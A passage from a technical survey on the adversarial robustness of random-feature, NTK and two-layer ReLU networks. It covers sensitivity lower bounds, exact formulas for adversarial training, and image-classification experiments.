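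The theorem assumes that the inputs are uniform on the sphere, that N is at most a fixed fraction (below 1) of d, and that the labels contain noise. It covers functions of the form f(x) = Σ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x), where K is the kernel of an infinitely wide random-feature model or the NTK of a two-layer network whose first layer is trained. Both ridge regression and exact fitting with the smallest possible weights produce functions of this form. If such a function has a training error below the noise variance, its average gradient is at least of order

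(ν² − training error) · √N,

up to logarithms. For random ReLU features, Dohmatob also proved that the exact fit has a Lipschitz constant of at most order √N, so the rate is correct.

A short calculation explains this rate. On the unit sphere, these kernels depend only on the inner product of the two inputs, so write K(x, x′) = κ(x·x′). Since N is below d, the training inputs are close to perpendicular, and fitting labels of size 1 takes coefficients cᵢ of size about 1. The gradient at a new input x is

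∇f(x) = Σ cᵢ κ′(xᵢ·x) xᵢ.

Each xᵢ·x is about 1/√d, so κ′(xᵢ·x) is close to κ′(0). The gradient is then a sum of N nearly perpendicular vectors of similar length, so its length is of order √N. With 400 examples, the length is about 20, up to a constant. Adding neurons cannot reduce it, because the width is already infinite.

The same calculation gives a much smaller gradient when the activation's average slope is zero. If every neuron receives a standard Gaussian input Z, then κ′(0) = (E[σ′(Z)])² for both kernels, which is the square of the average slope. When that slope is zero, κ′(xᵢ·x) is only of order 1/√d, and the gradient shrinks from √N to √(N/d), or from 20 to 0.7 for 400 examples in 784 dimensions. Dohmatob's theorem therefore requires κ′(0) to be nonzero, which holds for the ReLU and tanh but not for the absolute value.

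Dohmatob proved the same √N rate for random features of finite width k, but only when k is proportional to d. At that width the law of robustness already implies a Lipschitz constant of order √(Nd/k), which is √N. The case of finite models with more than Nd features remained open.

### Finite width and the exponent 1/6

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that such models are not robust either. They call a model robust if its sensitivity at a typical test input stays bounded as N and d grow, while its outputs stay of order 1. For random features they showed that the sensitivity is at least of order N^(1/6), with high probability. They made the following assumptions:

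- The inputs are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero, norm √d and isoperimetry.
- The labels are a function of the input plus independent noise with mean zero and variance ν².
- The activation is nonlinear and Lipschitz, its first two derivatives are Lipschitz, and its average slope E[σ′(Z)] is not zero. This allows tanh but excludes the ReLU.
- The width k is much larger than N ln³N and d ln⁴d, while ln⁸k is much smaller than d.
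- The number of examples satisfies N ln³N ≪ d^(3/2).

Gradient descent starts with the output weights at zero and converges to the smallest-norm weights that fit the training data exactly. The proof then has three steps.

**Noise fitting.** Let φ(x) be the vector of features of an input x, let Φ be the matrix with one row φ(xᵢ) per training example, and let K = ΦΦᵀ. The trained function depends linearly on the vector of labels Y, so its gradient at a test input z is A(z)Y, where

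A(z) = ∇φ(z)ᵀ Φᵀ K⁻¹.

The noise in Y is independent of A(z) and of the rest of Y, so the part of the gradient that comes from the noise is very unlikely to cancel the part that comes from the rest of Y. The noise part is a vector of length about ν‖A(z)‖_F, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The sensitivity is therefore at least (ν/2) · √d · ‖A(z)‖_F.

**Interaction matrix.** Bombari and colleagues next subtract from each feature its average over the inputs. Without this step, a component that all inputs share would swamp the estimates. They then approximate A(z) by the product of an interaction matrix and the inverse of the centred kernel matrix. Column i of the interaction matrix is the gradient, with respect to z, of the inner product between the features of z and the centred features of training example i. It shows how strongly a small move of z changes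 the similarity between the two. The whole matrix has norm

‖I(z)‖_F ≈ (E[σ′(Z)])² · k√(N/d).

Multiplying by the inverse kernel can shrink this norm by at most a factor of the kernel's largest eigenvalue, which is at most of order kN/d when N ≥ d.

Leaving out constants, the three estimates combine to

√d · k√(N/d) · d/(kN) = d/√N.

Adding features doesn't help, because it enlarges the interaction matrix and the kernel by the same factor, so the width k cancels.

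The exponent 1/6 comes from the assumption N ≪ d^(3/2), which implies d ≫ N^(2/3), so d/√N is larger than N^(2/3 − 1/2) = N^(1/6). The expression N^(1/6) is a simple lower limit that holds over the whole range of N, not the rate at which the sensitivity grows. For N ≤ d, the largest eigenvalue is only of order k, and the same product is √N, which is Dohmatob's rate. Beyond N = d, the lower bound falls as data are added, from √d to d^(1/4) at N = d^(3/2).

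For N = 60,000, the size of MNIST's training set, N^(1/6) is about 6.3. A sensitivity of 6.3 would not be alarming in itself, since a random linear classifier on the same images has a sensitivity of about 28 for outputs of size 1. At 6.3, changing an output of 1 to zero would take, to first order, a change of 16% of the input's norm. The true bound also includes unknown constants and the noise level ν, and MNIST's labels contain little noise. MNIST does not meet the theorem's assumptions either, since d^(3/2) is only about 22,000. It is even further from meeting the condition on ln⁸k, which, with a constant of 1, would limit an MNIST-sized model to fewer than ten features. The theorem therefore rules out robustness for random features in the limit of large N and d, but it does not give a usable number for a particular dataset.

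### An even activation

Bombari and colleagues also proved a positive result, for an NTK model. They start from a two-layer network whose neurons form two halves of k neurons each, with the same random first-layer weights but output weights of +1 in one half and −1 in the other. The halves cancel, so the network's initial output is zero everywhere. They then linearize the network in its first-layer weights, which gives p = 2kd trainable parameters, and fit the labels exactly. If the activation is even, meaning σ(−t) = σ(t), and N is at most of order k, the sensitivity at a typical test input is at most of order

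ln k · √(Nd/p).

This matches the lower bound in the law of robustness, apart from the logarithm. The sensitivity stays bounded once p exceeds Nd by a logarithmic factor, even if the labels are pure noise. A suitably scaled two-layer network trained by gradient descent behaves nearly the same way. Bombari and colleagues therefore regard the result as a proof of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's second conjecture, with sensitivity in place of the Lipschitz constant. The conjecture is that some two-layer networks attain the bound √(N/k).

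Their proof also requires k to be at most of order d. A robust model needs more neurons than examples, so the result establishes robustness only when there are fewer examples than input coordinates, but MNIST has 77 times as many examples as pixels per image. Cancelling the initial output also matters, because Wang and colleagues proved that gradient steps fool lazily trained networks that keep their random initial output.

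An even activation has opposite slopes at z and −z, so its average slope E[σ′(Z)] is zero. The leading term of the interaction matrix then vanishes, as does κ′(0) in the infinite-width calculation. This suggests that the activation matters more than the choice between random features and the NTK. Dohmatob's √N bound applies to infinitely wide NTK models with ReLU or tanh activations, even though these models have unlimited parameters.

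The symmetry also restricts what the model can learn. With an even activation, both kinds of model give x and −x the same output, so neither can represent a linear rule such as the sign of w·x. The steep part of the gradient in the earlier calculation comes from the linear component, which an even activation removes. The restriction may matter little for photographs, because the negative of a centred image is rarely a plausible image.

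Bombari and colleagues compared tanh with σ(t) = t² in simulations. They drew Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000, trained on 400, 800 or 1,600 examples, and averaged over ten trials. For random features with tanh, the sensitivity levelled off as the number of features grew. With t² it was much lower and kept falling. NTK models behaved the same way, with tanh levelling off at about ten times the sensitivity of t². The difference also appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theorem for the NTK model covers t², but the random-feature theorem doesn't, so the low sensitivity of random features with t² is an experimental finding.

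In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that more random features made image classifiers more robust. The features approximated Gaussian or Laplacian kernels. The share of test images classified correctly under attack rose steadily with the number of features for Gaussian kernels and more erratically for Laplacian ones, except when the classifier with Laplacian features was trained with squared loss.

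These results are compatible with Bombari's theorem. Yadav and colleagues kept the dataset fixed while adding features, whereas the theorem describes how a lower limit on the sensitivity changes with N and d. A model can improve for a long time before it reaches that limit. The limit is also proportional to the label noise, which is low in datasets of clothing or handwritten characters.

### What sensitivity measures

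Sensitivity is a weaker measure than the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope over all inputs. The two differ greatly for the network with one neuron per example. All of its neurons are off at nearly every new input, so its sensitivity there is zero, while its Lipschitz constant can be close to 10. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient. Therefore, no universal law could give a lower bound on sensitivity at typical inputs, and the results of Dohmatob and of Bombari and colleagues must depend on how their particular models fit the data.

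The adversarial distance depends on the size of the output as well as on sensitivity. For example, a linear model fitted exactly to N random ±1 labels, with N well below d, has a weight vector of length about √N. At a training input the output is ±1, so the boundary is at a relative distance of about 1/√N. At a new input the output is about √(N/d), so the relative distance is about 1/√d, the same as for a random linear classifier. With N = 400 and d = 784, the two distances are 5% and 3.6%.

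An even activation does not change the order of the distance from a typical new input to the decision boundary. In an infinitely wide NTK model with σ(t) = t², fitted to the same random labels, the output and the gradient at a new input are both smaller by a factor of about √d, so their ratio, which estimates this distance, is still of order 1/√d. The model is robust in Bombari's sense and at its training inputs, where the outputs are ±1, but a small perturbation still flips its prediction at a typical new input. With informative labels, the outputs at new inputs can be of order 1, as Bombari and colleagues assume, and low sensitivity then does suggest that the boundary is far away.

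Even then, high sensitivity only suggests that an adversarial example exists nearby, and low sensitivity doesn't certify robustness within any radius, because Bombari and colleagues don't prove that their trained models are locally linear.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, avoided the first-order approximation by bounding the worst squared error within a distance r of a test input. They kept the dimension d fixed and let the number of training inputs N grow. If a ReLU NTK model fits noisy labels exactly, its expected worst-case error is at least of order ln(N r^d), which grows without limit. About N r^d training inputs lie within the attacker's reach, and the model reproduces the noisy label at each one. The attacker can move to the input with the largest noise, and the largest of m Gaussian noise terms has a square of about 2 ln m.

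This argument assumes nothing about the network except that it fits the training data exactly, so an even activation would not prevent the problem. It does require a dense training set. In high dimensions, a training input usually has no others nearby, so the theorem doesn't contradict the positive NTK result for N below d.

Both the law of robustness and Hou's lower bound assume that the model fits the noise, which early stopping can prevent. Hou and colleagues proved that, with a suitable stopping time, the same NTK model attains the best possible rate for worst-case error. In their experiments on synthetic data with one and five input dimensions, and on a diabetes dataset with ten, the worst-case error fell and then rose as training continued.

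## Adversarial training of random features: formulas and experiments

Bombari's lower bound for fitted random-feature models gives only an order of magnitude and applies to models fitted to unaltered inputs. Adversarial training instead fits the output weights to inputs perturbed to raise the loss. Theorists have calculated the resulting test error, including constants, in the proportional limit, where the number of training examples N, the input dimension d and the width k grow together in fixed ratios.

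### Why fixed ratios give exact formulas

Most of the earlier proofs bound a random quantity at every point of a large grid, and each such bound loses a constant factor. In the proportional limit, many of the same quantities converge to fixed values that depend only on the ratios, so no bound is needed.

Let W be a k × d matrix whose rows are random unit vectors. If k stays fixed while d grows, the rows become perpendicular and all eigenvalues of WWᵀ tend to 1. If k grows in proportion to d, any two rows still become nearly perpendicular, but the number of pairs also grows, and their small overlaps add up and spread the eigenvalues out. For k = d/4, the eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the share that falls in any interval. The test error of a fitted linear model depends on averages over such eigenvalues, so it also tends to a fixed number.

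This limit keeps the number of features per example, k/N, as a variable, whereas infinite-width theory covers only very large k/N. The formulas can also be accurate at small sizes. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) reports a close match between its formulas and simulations at d = 100 and N = 300.

### The min–max problem and its Gaussian equivalent

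Hassani and Javanmard draw each input x from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, so its norm is about √d. The label is y = β·x + ξ, where β is an unknown vector of length 1 and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance τ². The model is f(x) = Σ θⱼσ(wⱼ·x), where the wⱼ are random unit vectors and σ is a ReLU shifted to have mean zero. Training chooses the output weights θ to minimize

Σᵢ max (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + uᵢ))²,

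where the maximum is over all perturbations uᵢ with ℓ2 norm at most ε. The adversarial risk is the expected value of the same worst-case squared error on a new input.

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the inner maximum has a simple solution. The attacker can change the output by up to ε‖w‖ and pushes it away from the label, so the worst error is |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖. Hassani and Javanmard proved that nearly the same formula holds for random ReLU features:

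max |y − f(x + u)| ≈ |y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖.

The adversarially trained model is locally linear because a perturbation of bounded length can switch few neurons on or off. Only about d^(2/3) neurons receive an input within d^(−1/3) of zero, and the perturbation can change the inputs of only about d^(2/3) others by more than that. All remaining neurons stay on or stay off, so they respond linearly. The fitted output weights are at most of order √(ln d/d) each, so the neurons that may switch contribute an error of only about d^(−1/6), up to logarithms. The proofs for random networks rely on random output signs, but this argument requires only that no single output weight is large.

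The gradient norm is also nearly the same at almost all training inputs. Calling this common value G, and leaving out terms that vanish in the limit, we get

G² = ¼‖Wᵀθ‖² + ¼‖θ‖².

The next step replaces the features with simpler ones. Each feature σ(wⱼ·x) is the sum of a linear part ½wⱼ·x and a nonlinear part with standard deviation 0.30 that is uncorrelated with it. Hassani and Javanmard proved that replacing the nonlinear parts with independent Gaussian noise does not change the limiting adversarial risk. The output adds up many features with small weights, so by a version of the central limit theorem only the means and covariances of the features matter. In this equivalent problem, the error on an unperturbed test input is Gaussian with variance

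M² = τ² + ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖² + 0.09‖θ‖²,

and the adversarial risk is

M² + ε²G² + 2√(2/π) εMG.

It remains to find the θ that training selects, which depends on an N × k table of random features. The convex Gaussian min–max theorem simplifies problems of the form

min over θ, max over v, of vᵀXθ + φ(θ, v),

where X is a matrix of independent Gaussians and φ is convex in θ and concave in v. It replaces vᵀXθ with ‖θ‖ g·v + ‖v‖ h·θ, where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors, and the minimum has the same limit. With N = 300 and k = 600, this leaves 900 random numbers in place of 180,000. The new problem depends on θ and v only through a few lengths and inner products, and Hassani and Javanmard reduced it to an optimization over five numbers, which a computer solves quickly.

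### When extra features raise the adversarial risk

When ε is negligible, the formula reproduces the known "double descent" curve. The test error peaks when the number of features equals the number of examples, then falls as features are added, and is lowest at infinite width.

With an attacker and three examples per input dimension, however, the adversarial risk is lowest at some finite k above N and then rises as features are added. This happens for ε up to 0.5 without label noise and for ε up to 0.05 with τ² = 0.5. Extra features do more harm when there is more data per dimension. In one plot, for ε = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the risk rises over the whole range of k/N. In another, the best model has fewer features than examples whenever N is at least 10d.

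The formulas suggest a reason. A wide model can nearly fit its training labels, which leaves a training loss of about ε²G². For ε = 0.1 and G = 1, that is only 0.01, so reducing the slope barely lowers the loss. On a new input the error M is not zero, and the risk also includes the product term 2√(2/π) εMG, which is 0.16 for M = 1. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, found a related effect in linear regression. When each training step uses a fresh example, adversarial training behaves like ordinary training with a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared weights) whose strength depends on the ratio of the weight norm to the current error. A model with many features trained on a fixed dataset, unlike one trained on fresh examples, can memorize noise, and the effective penalty then fades as the training errors shrink.

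This does not contradict the law of robustness, which gives a minimum number of parameters that a smooth model needs to fit noisy labels. A small model can be smooth because it does not fit the noise.

### Perturbations that change the true label

For ε ≥ 1, adversarial training gives a higher risk than a model that outputs zero everywhere, whose risk is 1 + τ². As the number of features k grows, the risk rises, peaks at some k above N and then declines, but it always stays above 1 + τ².

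Much of this comes from how the task is defined. A perturbation of length 1 along β changes the true value β·x by 1, or one standard deviation, but the adversarial risk still compares the model's output with the old label. Even the perfect predictor f(x) = β·x therefore has a risk of 2.63 when ε = 1 and τ² = 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the zero function. At this noise level, the zero function minimizes the risk formula among all linear predictors once ε exceeds about 1.02. Random features can't improve on that in the equivalent Gaussian problem, since their nonlinear parts only increase M and G.

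Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these cases. They call an attack consistent if it flips the model's decision and leaves the true score unchanged. If the truth is the sign of w\*·x and the model is the sign of w·x, a consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to w\*. In ℓ2, one of size ε exists exactly when

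ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|,

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to w\*. For standard Gaussian inputs and ε = 1, an unrestricted attacker can flip the decision on 68% of inputs, whether the model is perfect or random. A consistent attacker can flip 68% for a model perpendicular to the truth, 34% for a model whose weight vector has cosine 0.9 with w\*, and none for a perfect model.

An attack that must keep the score fixed is more constrained than one that must keep only the label fixed. The consistent error is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error is an upper bound. Experiments on images assume perturbations are too small to change what the picture shows. Hassani and Javanmard's risk includes attacks that change the true value, so their results for large ε have no direct counterpart in those experiments. Their results for ε = 0.1 are less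 affected, because such a perturbation moves the true value by at most a tenth of its standard deviation.

### A quadratic target with unlimited data

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, studied ordinary training with infinitely many examples, which removes the effects of label noise and overfitting. Inputs are standard Gaussian, the target is f\*(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B) for a fixed matrix B, and k and d grow in proportion. They calculated the network's test error divided by the target's variance, and the network's mean squared gradient divided by that of the target.

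The table gives their results when B is a multiple of the identity, the activation is quadratic and the random weights have no preferred direction. Each entry lists the relative error, then the relative squared gradient.

| Training | k = d/2 | k = d | k = 3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer trained by stochastic gradient descent | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| NTK model without the initial output | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
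| Random features | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.75 |

For other targets, the error and gradient of a random-feature model depend on how well the covariance Γ of the first-layer weights matches B. Dohmatob and Bietti measure this match by the alignment α = tr(BΓ)/(‖B‖‖Γ‖), using Frobenius norms. As k/d grows, the relative error tends to 1 − α² and the relative squared gradient to α². If half of B's eigenvalues are 1, the other half are −1 and the weights have no preferred direction, then α = 0, so the model learns nothing and its gradient vanishes.

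Dohmatob and Bietti describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since the two numbers add up to 1. With quadratic activations, the trade-off follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the trained function and its error are perpendicular and so their variances add up to the target's. For any function of the form xᵀAx − tr(A), the mean squared gradient is twice the variance, so a model with a smaller gradient has learned less of the target. Its gradient relative to its own output is the same as the target's, and the typical distance to a sign change is about 0.7/√d of the input's norm in every case, by a first-order estimate.

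They also studied lazy training that keeps the random network's initial output. According to their theorem, this output leaves the test error unchanged but adds its squared gradient to the trained model's. These statements can't both be true of the fully trained function. When k ≥ d, the test error is zero, so the trained function equals the target and must have the same gradient. The linearized model can cancel its initial output exactly by moving each weight vector wⱼ by −½wⱼ. The formula instead matches the gradient of the correction that training adds to the initial function. Their simulations agree with the formula, so the simulations may have measured only the correction.

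Initialization can still matter when data are limited, because gradient descent then leaves part of the initial random function unchanged, as in the lazily trained networks that Wang and colleagues studied.

### Random features on image datasets

Yadav and colleagues ran experiments comparing random-feature classifiers with kernel machines and neural networks. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities K(x, xᵢ) to the training examples. They mainly used the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2s²) and the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖/s), where s is a length scale. Random cosine features approximate both kernels, and the approximation becomes exact as k grows.

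The experiments tested random-feature classifiers on FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). The classifiers for each of the 45 pairs of classes had 5,000 or 20,000 features, and those for all ten classes had between 10,000 and 60,000. The main attack was 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps the perturbation within the permitted size. The results were checked with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs.

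The table shows the percentage of FashionMNIST test images that each classifier labelled correctly under PGD attack, for each limit on the change per pixel. None of these models had adversarial training. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and WideResNet is a much larger one.

| Classifier | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian random features, k = 50,000 | 89.7 | 78.5 | 63.7 | 42.9 | 28.3 | 6.9 |
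| LeNet | 90.5 | 74.8 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 55.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Exact Laplacian kernel, squared loss | 90.3 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 66.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 |

Gaussian random features are slightly less accurate than either network on clean images but more robust to attacks. The infinite-width model, an exact Gaussian kernel with logistic loss, classified 87.0% of clean images correctly and 72.3% under attack at 8/255, so 50,000 features are still much less robust than the infinite-width model. SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD on the Gaussian features, leaving accuracy at 49.2% at 8/255, which suggests that misleading gradients did not inflate the PGD accuracies.

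Laplacian random features gave the opposite result. On KMNIST with 50,000 features and a permitted change of 20/255, PGD left 81.1% of images correctly classified, but SPSA left only 8.6%. This classifier is far less robust than LeNet, even though LeNet kept only 57.6% under PGD. The Laplacian kernel draws its weight vectors from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, so some are very long and their cosines oscillate over tiny distances. The gradient at x is then a poor guide to the output a short distance away, and an attack that follows it misses many adversarial examples. SPSA compares outputs at points slightly farther apart, which averages out the fastest oscillations. The same problem affects the comparisons on pairs of classes, where 5,000 Laplacian features looked slightly less robust than the networks and 20,000 looked about equal.

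### Do the theory and the experiments conflict?

Yadav and colleagues concluded that the steady gain from extra Gaussian features casts doubt on whether Hassani and Javanmard's result holds in practice. They suggested that the result is too pessimistic because it assumes isotropic features. But the two studies differ in many other ways.

| | Hassani and Javanmard | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
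| Task | Regression, squared error | Classification, accuracy |
| Training | Adversarial, with a vanishing ridge penalty | Standard, with a tuned ridge penalty |
| Inputs | Independent Gaussian coordinates | Images |
| True rule | Linear, with or without noise | Unknown |
| Features | ReLU | Cosine |
| Sizes | k, N and d grow in proportion | N and d fixed, k varies |
| Features per example | From near 0 to well above 1 | About 0.2 to 1 for ten classes; 0.4 and 1.7 for pairs |

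The ten-class experiments stop roughly where the number of features reaches the number of training images, so they barely enter the range in which the theory predicts harm for small datasets. But FashionMNIST has 77 images per input dimension, and at a similar ratio the risk in Hassani and Javanmard's formula is already rising while k is below N.

The true rule probably matters more. A linear rule in d dimensions needs only about d features, and in the theory further features mostly help the model fit noise. On the image datasets, accuracy on clean images also rose with k, so the extra features were still helping the classifier learn the task. Part of the rise in accuracy under attack, which can't exceed accuracy on clean images, may therefore reflect better classification.

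The ridge penalty could also explain some of the difference. Yadav and colleagues chose its strength by accuracy on validation images, which limits how much the model fits noise. Hassani and Javanmard let the penalty go to zero, so their curves don't show whether a well-chosen penalty would remove the harm from extra features.

Vilucchio and colleagues derived exact formulas for adversarially trained linear classifiers whose inputs are features of hidden variables. They found that the effect of extra parameters depends on the error measure as well as the regime. More parameters can lower the overall robust error but make the model more vulnerable on some inputs, and the trends for consistent attacks can reverse when the number of parameters becomes very large. This theory covers classification, so it is closer to the image experiments than Hassani and Javanmard's regression model, and it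 does not predict that more features always hurt.

The results are therefore compatible. Hassani and Javanmard proved that extra features can hurt an adversarially trained model, and Yadav and colleagues showed that they can help a conventionally trained one on real images. A direct test would be to train random-feature classifiers adversarially on images, with k well above N and several strengths of ridge penalty. Yadav and colleagues trained neural networks and exact Gaussian kernel machines adversarially, but not random-feature classifiers. The kernel machines became more robust than conventionally trained ones, so adversarial training can work with unlimited features, but the experiment didn't test whether a finite number would have worked better.

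## Proofs for networks whose weights are trained

The vulnerability proofs for random networks rely on a bounded output, a large gradient and local linearity. Training the hidden weights can undermine all three. These properties survive if the weights move only slightly, and the same attack works. When the weights move far, theorists need a different argument, based on the solutions that training tends to reach. Almost all of these theorems concern two-layer networks. Below, N is the width, n is the number of training examples and k is the number of clusters in the data.

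### How far the weights can move

Wang and colleagues studied the same two-layer ReLU network as Bubeck and colleagues, with fixed random output signs aᵢ, but they used inputs of norm 1 and initialized the first-layer weights as standard Gaussians. Each first-layer vector wᵢ starts with length about √d, and training may move it by up to C₀/√N, where C₀ is a constant. For example, with d = 784, N = 100,000 and C₀ = 10, a vector of length about 28 may move by up to about 0.03.

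If the width N is between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24), then for any input chosen before the initial weights, one gradient step of length about 1/√d flips the sign of the output with high probability. If the unspecified constant is 1, a width can satisfy both limits only when d is above about 3 million.

The theorem holds for all permitted weights, however they were trained. The input can even be a training example, as long as it was chosen independently of the initial weights. Adversarial training cannot help either while the weights stay within the limit. For any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere, the network misclassifies at least 90% of them, either as they are or after a perturbation of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

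The output stays bounded because these movements change it by at most C₀ in total. The gradient's norm starts at about 0.71√d. Training can switch neuron i on or off at x only if wᵢ·x, which is initially a standard Gaussian, starts within C₀/√N of zero. At most about C₀√N neurons do, or roughly 2,500 of the 100,000 in the example above. The movement of the weight vectors themselves changes the gradient by at most C₀, which is small next to √d in high dimensions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm stays above √d/4.

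Local linearity still holds for a similar reason. When the weights and the input both move, the number of neurons that can switch is of the same order as before, so the gradient changes by much less than √d during the step.

How much a network can learn within these limits depends on the task. To fit n random ±1 labels on perpendicular inputs, each neuron must move by an average of order √(n/N), so C₀ must grow like √n. Easy tasks need a smaller C₀. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart with a test error below 1% while keeping C₀ at 10.

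An earlier proof that adversarial training converges in the lazy regime assumed that a robust network exists near the random initialization. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false, although their setting differs from the proof's in its activations and output layer.

### A shared direction in the adversarial noise

In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) computed a one-step gradient attack for each input and gave the perturbation the same label as its input. They proved that a linear classifier can separate the perturbations by label, both for random two-layer networks and for networks in the NTK regime.

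For random ReLU networks, the vector g = (1/√N) Σ aᵢwᵢ, which Bubeck and colleagues used to attack many inputs at once, gives a simple explanation of why a hyperplane can separate adversarial perturbations by label. The gradient of f at any typical input is g/2 plus a remainder nearly perpendicular to g. An attack on an input x with label y moves it along −y∇f(x), so the perturbation's inner product with g is negative when y = 1 and positive when y = −1. The hyperplane perpendicular to g therefore separates the perturbations for the two labels.

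Zhang and colleagues also found that a linear classifier trained on the perturbations of training examples worked well on the perturbations of test examples. They concluded that the attack shifts the whole data distribution in a consistent way. The perturbations became less separable further from the random start, but they were still much easier to classify than the original inputs.

### Random weights that training never changes

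Training can transform a network's behaviour on the data while leaving part of its random initialization unchanged. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assumed that all the data lie in a linear subspace with d − ℓ dimensions. A gradient step on the logistic loss changes each first-layer weight vector by a linear combination of training inputs, which also lies in the subspace. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore never changes during training.

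Melamed and colleagues kept the output weights fixed at ±1/√N and initialized the first-layer weights with variance 1/d. If a share s of the neurons is active at an input x in the subspace, then with high probability the part of the gradient at x perpendicular to the subspace has norm at least √(sℓ/2d). This bound holds for any number of training examples, however they are arranged within the subspace.

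For example, suppose the data occupy 28 of 784 dimensions and half the neurons are on. The bound is 0.49, and the typical value is about 0.69. The full gradient of a random ReLU network has norm 0.71, so nearly all of it would remain after training.

For narrow networks, Melamed and colleagues also proved that a perturbation perpendicular to the data flips the output. The proof requires

ℓ ≥ 32(N − 1) ln(N²d).

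In the example, this allows at most three neurons. The perturbation points along the projection of g onto the directions perpendicular to the data, so the same direction works for every input in the subspace. The perturbation's length is of order |f(x)| if ℓ is proportional to d and a constant fraction of the neurons that oppose the current prediction are active.

The output f(x) grows during training, but only a little at the inputs that are hardest to classify. Once an input's output reaches ln²d on the correct side, its logistic loss is almost flat, so the output barely grows further in any number of training steps polynomial in d. At the hardest inputs, the size of the adversarial perturbation is a power of ln d, which for large d is much smaller than √d, the norm of an input with coordinates of size 1.

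These perturbations move an input away from the examples of both classes, so there is no reason in the data for the label to change. They can also be reduced without adversarial training. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2sℓ). Reducing β from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings this bound below 1/√d. To a first-order approximation, changing the output by 1 then takes a perturbation of order √d. For d = 784, the initial weights would be about 40 times smaller than usual.

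An ℓ2 penalty on the weights has the same effect. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies the perpendicular part of every weight vector by 1 − ηλ, because only the penalty changes that part. If ηλ = 0.001, about 3,700 steps shrink it by a factor of 40.

Neither remedy addresses perturbations within the subspace. When Melamed and colleagues attacked trained three-layer networks, smaller initial weights increased the distance to the decision boundary off the subspace but hardly changed it within the subspace. Real images also lie near a subspace rather than exactly in one. The first 153 principal components of MNIST contain 95% of its variance, as do the first 216 of CIFAR-10. The remaining variance gives training some influence over the other directions, and the theorem does not describe that influence.

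### Large margins without robustness

In the feature-learning regime, a network can be fragile even along directions that training has shaped. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks with biases, whose weights are trained by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss.

Their proof builds on earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights θ grow without limit while their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of the problem

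minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Such a point need not be the minimum. Only the direction of the weights matters for classification, because multiplying them all by a positive number does not change the sign of the output.

For a linear classifier w·x, this problem also maximizes the distance from the training inputs to the decision boundary. An input with |w·x| ≥ 1 is at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so smaller weights mean greater robustness. In a two-layer network, however, small weights do not imply a small gradient at the training inputs.

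Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d perpendicular inputs xⱼ of norm √d, half of them in each class. Two networks with d neurons each output exactly yⱼ at xⱼ:

- Σ yⱼ σ(2xⱼ·x/d − 1)
- Σ yⱼ σ(xⱼ·x/d)

In the first network, a negative bias keeps each neuron well below its activation threshold at all training inputs but one. Changing the network's prediction takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2, or half the input's norm. The second network has no biases, and its squared weights add up to about half as much, so it has a better margin in the sense of the problem above. But at each training input, all of its neurons but one are exactly at their threshold. A perturbation that combines all the inputs of the opposite class therefore activates half the network at once. A length of 2√2 is enough to change the output from 1 to −1, which for d = 784 is 10% of the input's norm.

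The theorem extends this to any network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width. The training inputs must have norm √d and be nearly perpendicular, with

n ≤ (d + 1) / [3(p + 1)],

where p is the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| between different inputs. If each class contains at least a constant share of the examples, a perturbation of length of order √(d/n) flips the prediction at every training input. A network with one neuron per example could instead withstand perturbations of order √d.

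The KKT conditions make each weight vector a combination of training inputs:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ,

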